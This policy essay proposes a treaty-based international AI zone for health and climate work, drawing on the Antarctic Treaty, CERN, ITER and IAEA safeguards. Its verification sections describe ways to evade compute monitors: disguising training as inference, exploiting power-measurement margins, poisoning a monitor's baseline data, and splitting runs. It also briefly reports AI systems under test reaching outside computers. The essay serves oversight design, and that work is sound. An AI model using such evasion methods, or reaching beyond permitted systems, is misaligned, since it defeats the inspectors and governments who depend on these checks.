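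Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and, unlike India's vague 1956 promise, names what it forbids, including military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Soldiers and military equipment may still support research, so a navy ship can supply a scientific station. A zone's rule could similarly accept X-rays from a military hospital but forbid software that selects targets.

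Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives every member with a vote the right to send its own citizens to inspect any station at any time, without permission. They may also inspect ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. This is nearly the opposite of CERN's immunity. A zone would need elements of both, and its buildings should be closed to the host's police but open to inspectors from the other members. If the founding treaty copied only CERN's clauses, a Director-General who was breaking the rules could have the right to turn inspectors away.

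Seven of the original signatories to the Antarctic Treaty claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. Article IV suspended these disputes without settling them. Countries kept their existing claims but may not make new ones, and nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. A zone could use a similar rule to include governments that don't recognise each other. Its members would agree that joining a project does not affect a government's position on another member's legitimacy or borders.

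The Antarctic Treaty is only a partial model for cooperation on AI. In 1959 Antarctica was not helping any government win wars or earn much money, so governments gave up little by agreeing not to use it for military purposes. They already use AI both in war and to make money. The treaty is a better guide for specialised medical work, where governments also have little to give up.

Any UN member may join the Antarctic Treaty, but countries other than the original signatories get a vote only once they do substantial research in Antarctica, for example by building a station. A zone could let countries earn votes in a similar way, by contributing data and scientists as well as money.

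### How CERN began and how it votes

After the Second World War many of Europe's best physicists left for the United States, and no European country could afford to build the largest machines alone. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO's members to support regional laboratories. On 15 February 1952 European governments opened for signature an agreement setting up a provisional council. The council chose Geneva as the site that October, and the canton's voters approved the choice in June 1953 by 16,539 votes to 7,332. Twelve states founded CERN under the Convention, which entered into force on 29 September 1954.

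The process took just under five years, which is a long time in AI. But the provisional council was planning machines and choosing a site before the final treaty existed. The tuberculosis partners could also start under a short agreement while their parliaments considered a longer one, provided that nobody handed over sensitive data or tools before the rules were in force.

Each member state can send up to two delegates to CERN's governing Council but has only one vote. A simple majority decides ordinary questions. Budgets need two-thirds of the states that vote, while new programmes and the scale of contributions need two-thirds of all members. In a Council of twelve where only nine vote, six votes would pass a budget, but a new programme would need eight. Admitting a new member takes a unanimous vote, and amendments to the Convention need every member's written acceptance.

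CERN's members must join at least one programme that its Convention classes as basic, but can otherwise choose which to join. They pay for and vote on only the programmes they have joined, with a few exceptions. Under the same rules, the countries with X-ray archives could join the tuberculosis programme and stay out of one that predicted, say, which visa applicants would need expensive treatment. Their partners could still pursue the visa programme, but would have no claim to the archives if the founders limited the use of each country's data to the programmes it had joined. CERN's Convention has no such limit, because data on particle collisions doesn't raise privacy concerns.

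The Convention also bars the Director-General and staff from taking instructions from any government, and bars governments from trying to influence them. A zone would need the same rule for the people who run its computers, because they could otherwise pass a copy of the archive to their own ministry.

### Paying for it

CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, averaged over the latest three years for which figures exist. If three countries with average national incomes of 4, 2 and 1 trillion euros funded a zone costing 35 million euros a year under the same formula, they would pay 20, 10 and 5 million euros a year, or 57.1, 28.6 and 14.3 per cent of the cost.

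The Council can cap the share any one member pays towards a programme. If the three countries set a cap of 45 per cent, the largest would pay 15.75 million and the others would split the remaining 19.25 million two to one, paying about 12.8 and 6.4 million. The two smaller countries would each pay 28 per cent more than without the cap, but they would depend less on a partner whose departure could close the zone. The Council can also reduce the contribution of a country with special circumstances, such as a low income per person.

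Countries that join late have to pay towards equipment that the others have already bought. Otherwise, every government would have a reason to let the others build the zone and join once it worked. If a fourth country with an income of 1 trillion joined after the founders had spent 80 million on equipment, its share would be one-eighth and its full entrance fee would be 10 million. The founders would deduct this from their own future bills. The CERN Council sets the actual fee by a two-thirds majority. A full fee could shut out the poorest countries, so a health zone might waive it for a country that brought patients' data.

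A member whose arrears exceed two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the Council accepts that the cause is beyond the member's control. Iran's difficulty at SESAME would be a good case for that exception. Yugoslavia, one of CERN's twelve founders, left in 1961 because it could no longer afford membership.

### Equal and weighted votes

The three countries could have equal votes, as at CERN, or votes in proportion to what they pay. They could also combine the two, for example by dividing half of the votes equally and the other half in proportion to payments.

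| Votes | Shares of the vote | Who can pass a decision by more than half | Who can pass a decision by two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per state | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | Any two | Any two |
| By contribution | 57.1, 28.6, 14.3 | The largest alone | The largest and either of the others |
| Half equal, half by contribution | 45.2, 31.0, 23.8 | Any two | The largest and either of the others |

If each country had one vote, the two smaller countries could spend the largest country's 20 million euros against its wishes. If votes were proportional to payment and decisions needed a simple majority, the largest country could decide everything alone. Raising the threshold to two-thirds would still let it block any decision, but it would need the support of one other country to pass one.

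Voting weights can also give a misleading picture of influence. Under the two-thirds rule in the second row, the middle country pays twice as much as the smallest and has twice the votes, but the two have the same influence because the largest country can reach two-thirds with either of them. Raising the threshold to three-quarters would leave the smallest country with no influence, because it and the largest together have only 71.4 per cent of the votes, while the largest and middle countries already have enough without it. The founders should therefore list the winning combinations before they argue about percentages.

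Money is also a poor measure of what members contribute to a medical project. The two countries with the tuberculosis archives might be the poorest of the five, and voting weighted by financial contribution would then give these irreplaceable members the least say. One vote per state would give them an equal say. They could also ask for their X-rays to be credited as a contribution in kind, but ITER's experience is a reason for caution.

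### ITER and contributions in kind

The ITER fusion project has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU, as host, covers 5/11 of the construction cost and the others cover 1/11 each. Members make about 90 per cent of their contributions as finished components. Each component has an agreed value in a special unit of account, and the member receives credit for that value whatever the component costs to make.

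Governments like this arrangement because the money goes to their own companies, whose engineers learn to build parts of a fusion reactor. But the project's director can't simply dismiss a late supplier, because the supplier works for a member government. Cost overruns are also spread across seven national budgets, so nobody can say with confidence what ITER has cost in total.

Parts made in different places have to fit. ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the hot gas, consists of nine sectors that engineers must weld together. South Korea is making four and Europe five. The edges of the first sectors to arrive were too far out of shape to weld precisely without repairs, and engineers also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields. They had to take apart a section they had already installed.

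When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to spend about 5 billion euros on construction and start the machine in 2016. By 2016 the expected start had slipped to 2025, and cost estimates were usually close to 20 billion euros or more. In 2024 managers proposed spending another 5 billion euros and a new schedule, with research starting in 2034 and full fusion operation in 2039. In-kind contributions don't explain all of the delays and extra costs, since nobody had built such a machine before and the pandemic closed factories. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to fluctuating political and financial commitments. For example, the US Congress cut the American contribution for 2008 from the requested 160 million dollars to about 11 million.

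Mismatched contributions to an AI project are cheaper to fix than mismatched steel parts. If two hospitals define tuberculosis differently, radiologists can be paid to relabel the images. Late delivery is a bigger problem for chips. The Centre for Future Generations, a research institute in Brussels, puts an AI chip's average life at four years, so chips that arrive two years late may already be halfway to replacement. The zone could collect cash for computers and accept data in kind, with credit that depends on a check of the labels. It could also reduce the credit for late deliveries, which ITER's fixed values do not do.

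### CERN's break with Russia

CERN began working with Soviet physicists in the 1960s and continued through the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Russia never became a member, but it had observer status and supplied people and equipment. On 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the CERN Council suspended that status. It later decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. Around 500 scientists at Russian institutions lost access, and CERN had to replace about 40 million Swiss francs' worth of equipment that Russia had promised for the collider upgrade.

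Because of the break, the large experiments held papers back from journals for about a year, though they posted their results online. Their members could not agree on whether to list Russian institutions. CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, because several countries own the institute. Ukraine and some physicists objected that this exception left Russia a way to take part in CERN's work.

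Supporters of CERN's break with Russia argued that Russian institutes had backed the war and that some had military ties. Opponents said that individual physicists had not started the war, and that CERN existed partly to keep scientists talking when governments wouldn't. Both sides had a case, but the decision belonged to CERN's member governments, most of which were already imposing sanctions on Russia. CERN's ban on military research could not make it neutral while those governments decided whom it worked with.

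Russia's position at ITER was stronger because it is a full member and the agreement has no expulsion clause. Russia also makes components for the reactor, including one of its ring magnets, which it shipped to France in late 2022. Expelling Russia would have meant finding another supplier. A member with treaty rights and a role that is difficult to replace is therefore much safer from exclusion than a partner with a five-year agreement.

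That safety would be a problem for a zone tied to red lines, because if every member is irreplaceable, nobody can expel one that builds a mass surveillance system. The founders could limit expulsion to breaches of the agreed prohibitions and require independent findings first, so that members couldn't use it to punish unrelated foreign policy. If a member invaded another country, some governments would still withdraw, but they couldn't expel the invader. CERN's Convention allows the Council to remove a state that fails to meet its obligations, by a vote of two-thirds of all members, but doesn't count a war elsewhere as a breach.

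### Designs for a joint AI laboratory

AI researchers have borrowed ideas from these institutions for several years. The most detailed plan is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, which proposes a European laboratory. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, proposes a laboratory as part of a treaty. Tan and colleagues propose an AI company modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that France and Germany created and that Britain and Spain later helped.

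| | Centre for Future Generations | CIGI's joint laboratory | Airbus for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and European competitiveness | Develop systems too risky to allow elsewhere, for global benefit | Build and sell frontier models in the public interest |
| Members | EU and neighbouring states, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada | A core group of states, eventually all | Middle powers such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea |
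| Control | A board of government representatives | A political council, advised by scientists and an agency | A public-private consortium of national laboratories and companies |
| Cost | 30–35 billion euros over three years | No estimate | No full estimate; computing for a pilot costs about 150,000 dollars |

The Centre for Future Generations' plan (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) would spend about 25 billion euros of its budget on data centres. It would weight votes partly by each country's investment, require a weighted supermajority for major decisions, and perhaps give the European Commission a seat to break ties. The board would choose the Executive Director but stay out of daily management. The organisation would have stronger penalties than most international bodies, from suspending a member's vote to restricting its access to sensitive technology and finally expelling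 it. Full members could work on the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and see only lower-security work.

The plan rejects CERN's legal form as too slow and recommends a Joint Undertaking, a kind of public-private partnership under EU law. The Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers started work ten months after it was proposed. It then struggled to recruit specialists and, according to EU auditors, had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. A Joint Undertaking would also suit a worldwide zone poorly, because the tuberculosis partners outside Europe would join a body whose founding law only the EU could change.

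CIGI's laboratory would be part of a system with four levels of risk. AI with negligible global risk would need no international rules, and AI with manageable risk would need a licence. Only the joint laboratory could develop or run systems at the third level, after the council had authorised them. Nobody could build systems at the fourth level until better safeguards existed. The laboratory would therefore be a zone exempt from a prohibition, and it would need a nearly universal treaty to work. A later CIGI paper, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), looks for precedents in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the sealed facilities where scientists handle viruses such as Ebola. It also compares the laboratory with an American "AGI Manhattan Project". An X-ray model would belong at the lowest level, so the tuberculosis team would have no reason to enter CIGI's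 laboratory.

The Airbus plan is the most commercial. Each country would nominate a company, public laboratory or partnership to help train shared base models, which each country would then adapt to its own languages and run in its own data centres. Tan and colleagues would avoid permanent national quotas, because governments that insist on a fixed share of the work tend to choose suppliers for political reasons. They suggest starting with as few as two laboratories, ten people and 100,000 hours of chip time. About the budget, 150,000 dollars would cover the chip time but not the ten salaries. By September 2025 the team was helping partners plan the first steps, according to Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025).

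Other proposals also aim to develop frontier AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China to jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers a small coalition of companies and countries that grows over time. France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a non-profit laboratory with private partners in early 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* supports that plan and reports that the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 each year. At that rate, the cost would be about 43 times higher after three years (3.5³ ≈ 43), so a laboratory that could just afford to compete at launch would soon need far more money.

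The Centre's plan would cost 10 to 12 billion euros a year, much less than its competitors already spend. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expected American companies to spend more than 300 billion dollars on AI infrastructure that year and China nearly 100 billion. Leicht notes in *The Moonshot* that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that even companies close to the frontier see little commercial value in being second-best.

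### The missing parts of CERN

Hoos and Irgens, chair and deputy chair of the European confederation of AI laboratories CAIRNE, support a CERN for AI but argue that the EU has so far only used the name. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she had launched the idea. The Commission has since applied the comparison to a series of large computing centres called AI Gigafactories and to a set of research grants. Hoos and Irgens believe these lack what made CERN work: a treaty among states, independence from industry and from any single government or EU body, delegates with both scientific and political experience, long-term public money, one main site, and visiting scientists who take their knowledge home.

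They are right about the programmes. A computing centre that sells computing time to companies has no common research plan, and a grant that lasts a few years can't support a project that takes decades. Their list slightly simplifies CERN's rules, however. The CERN Convention allows each state two delegates but doesn't require either to be a scientist, and it lets CERN accept private gifts if the attached conditions suit its purposes.

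The Centre's plan would not meet everything on the list either, in some cases deliberately. It would take money from companies, rely on EU law and put only political representatives on its board, with scientists as advisers. The case for private money is that the laboratory would be enormously expensive and is meant to produce results that companies use. A zone for tuberculosis and weather models would need much less money, so it could accept only public funding without losing much. But it would gain less from a single site, because patients' data are easier to protect in the hospitals that already hold them.

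### A laboratory below the frontier

None of the three main designs would suit a health and climate zone as published. The best starting point is the part of the Centre's plan that covers applied programmes, which would develop AI for social problems, and lower-security work, which universities and partner laboratories could do in their own countries. Separated from the frontier laboratory, this part could serve public purposes without having to train the world's most powerful models. It would fit best under a small CERN-style treaty that let each country choose its programmes, a combination nobody has published.

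It could cost about 35 million euros a year, the figure used in the funding example, or about a three-hundredth of the annual cost of the Centre's full laboratory. The Centre estimates that 400 million euros can buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 80,000 euros each. A thousand chips would therefore cost 80 million euros, or 20 million a year over a four-year life. The remaining 15 million is an assumed 4 million a year for electricity and 11 million for a hundred staff. Relabelling X-rays and running clinical trials would cost extra.

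Countries could start even smaller. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed a multilateral institute with a laboratory at an established academic institution. A university could provide buildings, an ethics committee and staff who know how to hire foreigners, but not legal immunity like CERN's. That trade-off might be acceptable for five countries with one medical project.

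The hardest objection to a modest zone is that its models may go unused. Tan and colleagues complain that Europe's public laboratories have powerful computers but produce models that hardly anybody uses, because the researchers lack commercial skills and have little reason to develop a product. A health ministry could likewise leave a screening model unused. Under the Airbus plan, governments promise in advance to buy or use the product, a remedy that would transfer well to medicine. Before training begins, the five health ministries could agree on the accuracy, price and trial results that would commit their clinics to using the model. They could also set aside money for the laboratory tests that every positive X-ray will require.

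## Checking that work inside a zone keeps to the rules

A zone's inspectors would have to watch for three kinds of cheating. A team might do prohibited work on the shared machines, such as training a surveillance model in time booked for X-ray work. Someone might use models or skills from the zone for a forbidden purpose elsewhere, much as India used plutonium from a peaceful reactor in its 1974 test. A government might also use its membership as cover for a national programme, since a country in a health zone has a ready explanation for buying chips and hiring engineers. The zone's computer records could reveal prohibited work on the shared machines, but they would contain little about a copied model and nothing about a national programme run from a secret laboratory in another city.

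### How nuclear inspectors keep accounts

The IAEA has faced similar problems with nuclear material for decades. Its safeguards start with a government's declaration to the agency, which lists its nuclear sites and the type, quantity, form and location of all the material at each one, as Krawec describes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). The site's operators weigh and analyse the material. Inspectors then visit to count items, repeat some of the measurements, and check the seals and cameras they left last time.

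Next, the agency reconciles the figures. A plant that started the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 40 and shipped 30 should have 110. If inspectors find 109.5, the agency calls the missing half-kilogram "material unaccounted for". It reports its conclusions about each country roughly once a year.

A gap doesn't prove theft, because scales are imperfect and powder sticks to pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than the likely measurement error, which gets harder as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could go missing without exceeding the margin of error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Krawec says the system has succeeded because the agency compares what governments declare with what its inspectors find and with outside sources such as news reports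 and trade data.

### Why Iraq changed the inspections

The accounts cover only material that somebody has declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared reactor fuel in place. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, and at sites Iraq had never declared, scientists were working on several ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council's ceasefire terms gave them much wider access. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to keep them away from lorries carrying enrichment equipment.

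Iraq had also tried to exploit the roughly six-month gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to turn the inspected reactor fuel into a bomb before anyone noticed, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

The IAEA's board confirmed in 1992 that the agency could ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that governments can choose to accept. Those that do must declare more, including factories that make enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site and want to see another building. They can also take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

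If a zone's inspectors could enter only the hall with the registered computers, its founders would be repeating the mistake made at Tuwaitha. The founders would do better to write broad access into the first treaty, as was done in the Antarctic Treaty, because a government with something to hide is unlikely to agree to it later.

### An account of computing power

A zone would account for AI chips much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners would tell a central regulator which AI chips they have and where, and would update the record after every sale. Krawec suggests a fuller inventory that also covers memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. The regulator would keep this information confidential, as the IAEA does with governments' declarations, to make companies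 more willing to take part.

The zone would then log what each chip did and for how long, and inspectors would compare the logs with the training runs teams had declared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a way to check such logs. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns nothing else about the chip's work.

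Suppose the zone has 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that they average 40 per cent of that speed. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so in that time the chips perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶, or about 10²⁴ operations, which is the draft agreement's upper limit for a single training run.

If the declared projects add up to only 90 per cent of that total, 10²³ operations are missing. The gap might come from a secret training run, but it might also come from failed runs that nobody recorded, or from chips that averaged 36 per cent of their top speed instead of 40. Even an account accurate to within 1 per cent over the month could miss a run of 10²² operations, the draft's lower limit, which the whole pool could perform in about seven hours.

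The last step, testing the finished model, has no close equivalent in nuclear accounting. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that AI is still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it. A developer might also hand over a weaker model than the one it uses. Inspectors could guard against this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the model that came out of the training run, the model that was tested and the model the clinics later install all have the same hash, nobody has switched them.

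### Measuring chips from outside

The operator of the machines controls the logs and could falsify them, so researchers have looked for signals that inspectors could measure themselves. Much of the 2025 work set out frameworks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposed checking that declarations of work are accurate and that the work is permitted, then looking for undeclared work on known machines and for undeclared machines. In 2026 several teams tried parts of this on real chips.

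Training leaves a recognisable pattern in a chip's electricity supply, especially the drop in current when the software updates the model's parameters, a step that mostly moves data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model (inference) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

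Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates to a few parameters into long stretches of inference. The detector caught 48 to 88 per cent of these cases. Adding a rule based on the dip in current at each update raised this to at least 98 per cent. Disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent, depending on the model and the disguise.

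A detector trained on examples of cheating may miss a new method. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded only permitted work on the same type of chip and had software flag everything else. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. With a probe on each of the zone's 1,000 chips, that rate would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

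The recordings of permitted work also have to contain only permitted work. Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the monitor's alarm level. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

One meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. During training, a data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which monitoring this pattern detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise found escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but monitoring over a full day still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small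 trials, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. The method has not been tested in a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy an operation needs depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work could take anywhere from two to three units of energy per operation. A dishonest operator could do it at two units and use the third for a hidden operation in a format that needs less energy. The meter would show three units per declared operation, which is within the expected range, although the chip had done twice as many operations as declared.

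In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the real ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. One schedule hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's full capacity. In the worst case, the readings couldn't rule out 116 per cent, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. The strictest additional checks, which included repeating the declared work under observed conditions, reduced the uncertainty to 5.9 per cent. If the zone's chips behaved similarly, that would still allow about 1.5 × 10²³ hidden operations a month, fifteen times the draft agreement's lower limit.

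Network traffic is another clue to whether computers are training a model or answering requests. Computers that train one model together must keep exchanging corrections, while computers that answer separate requests have little to send each other. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports traffic between two machines with four chips in total of about a gigabyte a second during training and about ten kilobytes during inference. Capping the connection at a megabyte a second would make large-scale training impractically slow. The cap also remained effective against a training method that cut total traffic about a hundredfold. But it wouldn't affect the tuberculosis model, because that model can train on a single chip.

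Most of these experiments are also a poor fit for a zone, because they distinguish training from inference and a zone would allow both. An inspector who detected training at the tuberculosis laboratory would know that the team was working, but not whether it was following the rules. The methods would be more useful on machines reserved for running finished models, where any training would break the rules.

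### Repeating the work

Inspectors can check whether a team trained the model it declared by repeating part of the training. The team would give them its code and hashes of its data in advance, and save the model's parameters at regular intervals. Inspectors would then choose two consecutive saved copies, rerun the training from the earlier one on a machine they trust, and check whether the result matches the later one. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors would have to allow small differences, which a dishonest team might try to exploit.

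Recomputation suits a health zone well. The tuberculosis run takes about three and a half chip-hours, so inspectors could repeat all of it and compare the result with the model the team submitted. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, they would have to repeat only samples, because repeating even 1 per cent of it would occupy the whole pool for about seven hours.

Engineers are starting to build systems of this kind. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the company is working on a recomputation pilot with a rack of H200 chips and devices that copy network traffic. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project at a government-funded research institute that will use two servers with sixteen H100 chips in total. The system will check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute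 will then try to defeat it, following a plan that Lucid won't see in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

Sixteen chips are a small start, and Lucid says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The project aims to estimate compute from power readings with an error of at most 10 per cent. For the zone's pool, a 10 per cent error would be about 10²³ operations a month. Lucid also reports that most of the steps needed to turn laboratory methods into working systems, including physical security and secure servers for recomputation, are "not on track".

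*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, judges that governments could verify the use of AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, noting that the available methods vary in maturity and still need research and testing. A zone that opened today could register its chips, keep logs, repeat its small training runs and let inspectors visit, but relying on power sensors for more than a warning would be unwise.

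### What the compute account leaves out

Inspectors who tracked compute perfectly would still miss some of the most serious cheating. An AI model of a dangerous virus could be small enough to stay below every compute limit, so for biology, inspectors would also need to know which data the team used and what the finished model could do.

Someone could also change a model after it had passed its tests. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would take 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁷, or about 5 × 10¹⁷, operations, which is less than half the compute of the tuberculosis run. One of the zone's chips could do it in about 20 minutes. Inspectors would need to know about every change so that they could test the model again.

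More efficient methods would let teams do more within any fixed limit, so the zone's council would need to review its limits at least annually. A team could also split a large run into parts that each stay below a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run among several cloud providers to splitting up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Five national laboratories inside a zone could divide a run in the same way, so the inspectors should add up related runs before comparing them with the limits.

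Copying a finished model takes almost no compute, so a visitor could carry an image model out of the building on a phone without affecting the month's compute accounts. The model might also leave over the network, because a site's borders alone do not contain its software. AI systems under test reached outside computers in 2026, and GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, also lists unauthorised access to external databases among the documented problems. A zone would have to restrict outgoing connections and control who could download its models. These controls would be essential for a pathogen model that the members meant to keep private, but pointless for a tuberculosis model they meant to publish.

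Skills are even harder to account for. A draft treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would let inspectors interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and track where people with knowledge of forbidden research live and work. That might be feasible for the most advanced AI. The same website quotes the head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to build a frontier model. But many thousands of engineers know how to train an image model, and monitoring them for life because they once worked on tuberculosis would be oppressive and useless. A zone could reasonably reserve such measures for the few people who work on its most dangerous biology.

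### Programmes outside the zone

The hardest cheating to detect would be a national programme that used the zone as cover. A member's declared laboratory might keep perfect records while a second laboratory, with the same suppliers and some of the same staff, worked on a weapon. As in Iraq, inspectors would need information from outside the declared site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists possible sources, including satellite images, electricity use, customs records, large payments and whistleblowers.

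Most of these sources are better at revealing large projects. A pool of 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts, enough to stand out on any grid. A copy of the zone's own pool would need only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a large hospital, and could probably be hidden in one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. It warns that the physical signs of the largest training runs could fade within a decade if those runs can eventually do without big data centres.

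Customs records and suppliers' accounts would be more useful for catching a small programme. If a member bought 2,000 chips and registered 1,000 with the zone, inspectors could ask to see the other 1,000. Krawec also suggests a public database of AI news, research papers, patents and shipments of computing equipment, modelled on one that the IAEA searches for clues. Researchers could build it without government permission.

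Inspectors would then need the right to follow up on what they find. The zone's treaty could let them visit any site that shares staff, equipment or suppliers with the zone, although no published plan contains such a rule. Large members would probably resist it. A government that accepts inspection of a tuberculosis laboratory may not want foreigners in its data centres elsewhere, and the zone offers it too little to make up for that.

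Someone also has to be willing to request an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member has ever done so. A proposal from Uppsala University (2026) attributes this reluctance partly to violators having powerful allies. Under the proposal, unusual patterns of computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This would work only if the triggers produced far fewer false alarms than Kimpson's monitor would on a thousand chips.

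### Patients' records and trade secrets

A thorough inspector would want full access, which the members would have good reasons to restrict tightly. Someone checking that the training data are chest X-rays may also see a patient's name or HIV status. A company that has lent the zone an unreleased model may worry about what an inspector from a rival country will report at home.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors deal with trade secrets partly through "managed access". The operator may cover equipment or turn off screens, but must help the inspectors answer their questions in some other way. In computing, inspectors could receive hashes instead of files. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and send inspectors a hash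 of everything that passed through.

The operator would keep the original data. If an inspector later asked about a particular message, the operator would send it to a secure facility. Computers there would check whether the message matched the hash and complied with the rules, without showing the inspector its contents. The operator could also watch the connection to the inspectors to make sure that only hashes left the site.

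Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. It would not stop forbidden work, but it would make the results difficult to send out unnoticed. Someone could still carry data out on a memory stick, so guards would have to search visitors. Their paper, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that monitoring a data centre's outside connections would add less than 0.01 per cent to the initial cost. The share would probably be higher for a small zone, which would spread the development cost over far fewer chips.

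Inspectors could also protect privacy by checking only a random sample of the records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who has misreported one record in a thousand. In an archive of a million X-rays, inspectors would see only 0.3 per cent of the images. But if just 20 images were forbidden, the sample would have only a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. This could be a serious weakness in biology, where a few genetic sequences from a dangerous virus might matter. A program could search the whole dataset for such sequences and show inspectors only the matches.

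A hospital can't simply give away its patients' privacy the way a company can reveal its own secrets, so the zone's founders would need a legal basis for inspecting medical records. They could appoint doctors bound by confidentiality to examine samples on the hospital's own computers and pass on only their conclusions. With federated learning, the doctors would have to visit every hospital. These visits would be necessary even if the hospitals used hashes, because a hash can prove that a file hasn't changed since it was declared, but not that it contains what the hospital claimed.

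### Responding to a breach

Most discrepancies would turn out to be mistakes, so inspectors should first ask for an explanation. IAEA inspectors similarly raise a problem with the government, and if they can't resolve it, the agency's board can find the country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency may also withdraw its assistance, ask for equipment back and suspend the country's rights as a member.

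The zone's quickest sanction would be to suspend a member's access to its computers. The zone's director could do this within minutes and reverse it as easily if the inspectors proved wrong. The founders might let a suspension run for, say, 30 days before the council had to vote on extending it. Suspension would hurt a member that depended on the zone for computing, but would have little effect on one with large data centres of its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a much stronger penalty, which is to bar states that don't meet international safeguards from importing advanced chips. A zone couldn't impose that without the cooperation of the countries that make and export the chips.

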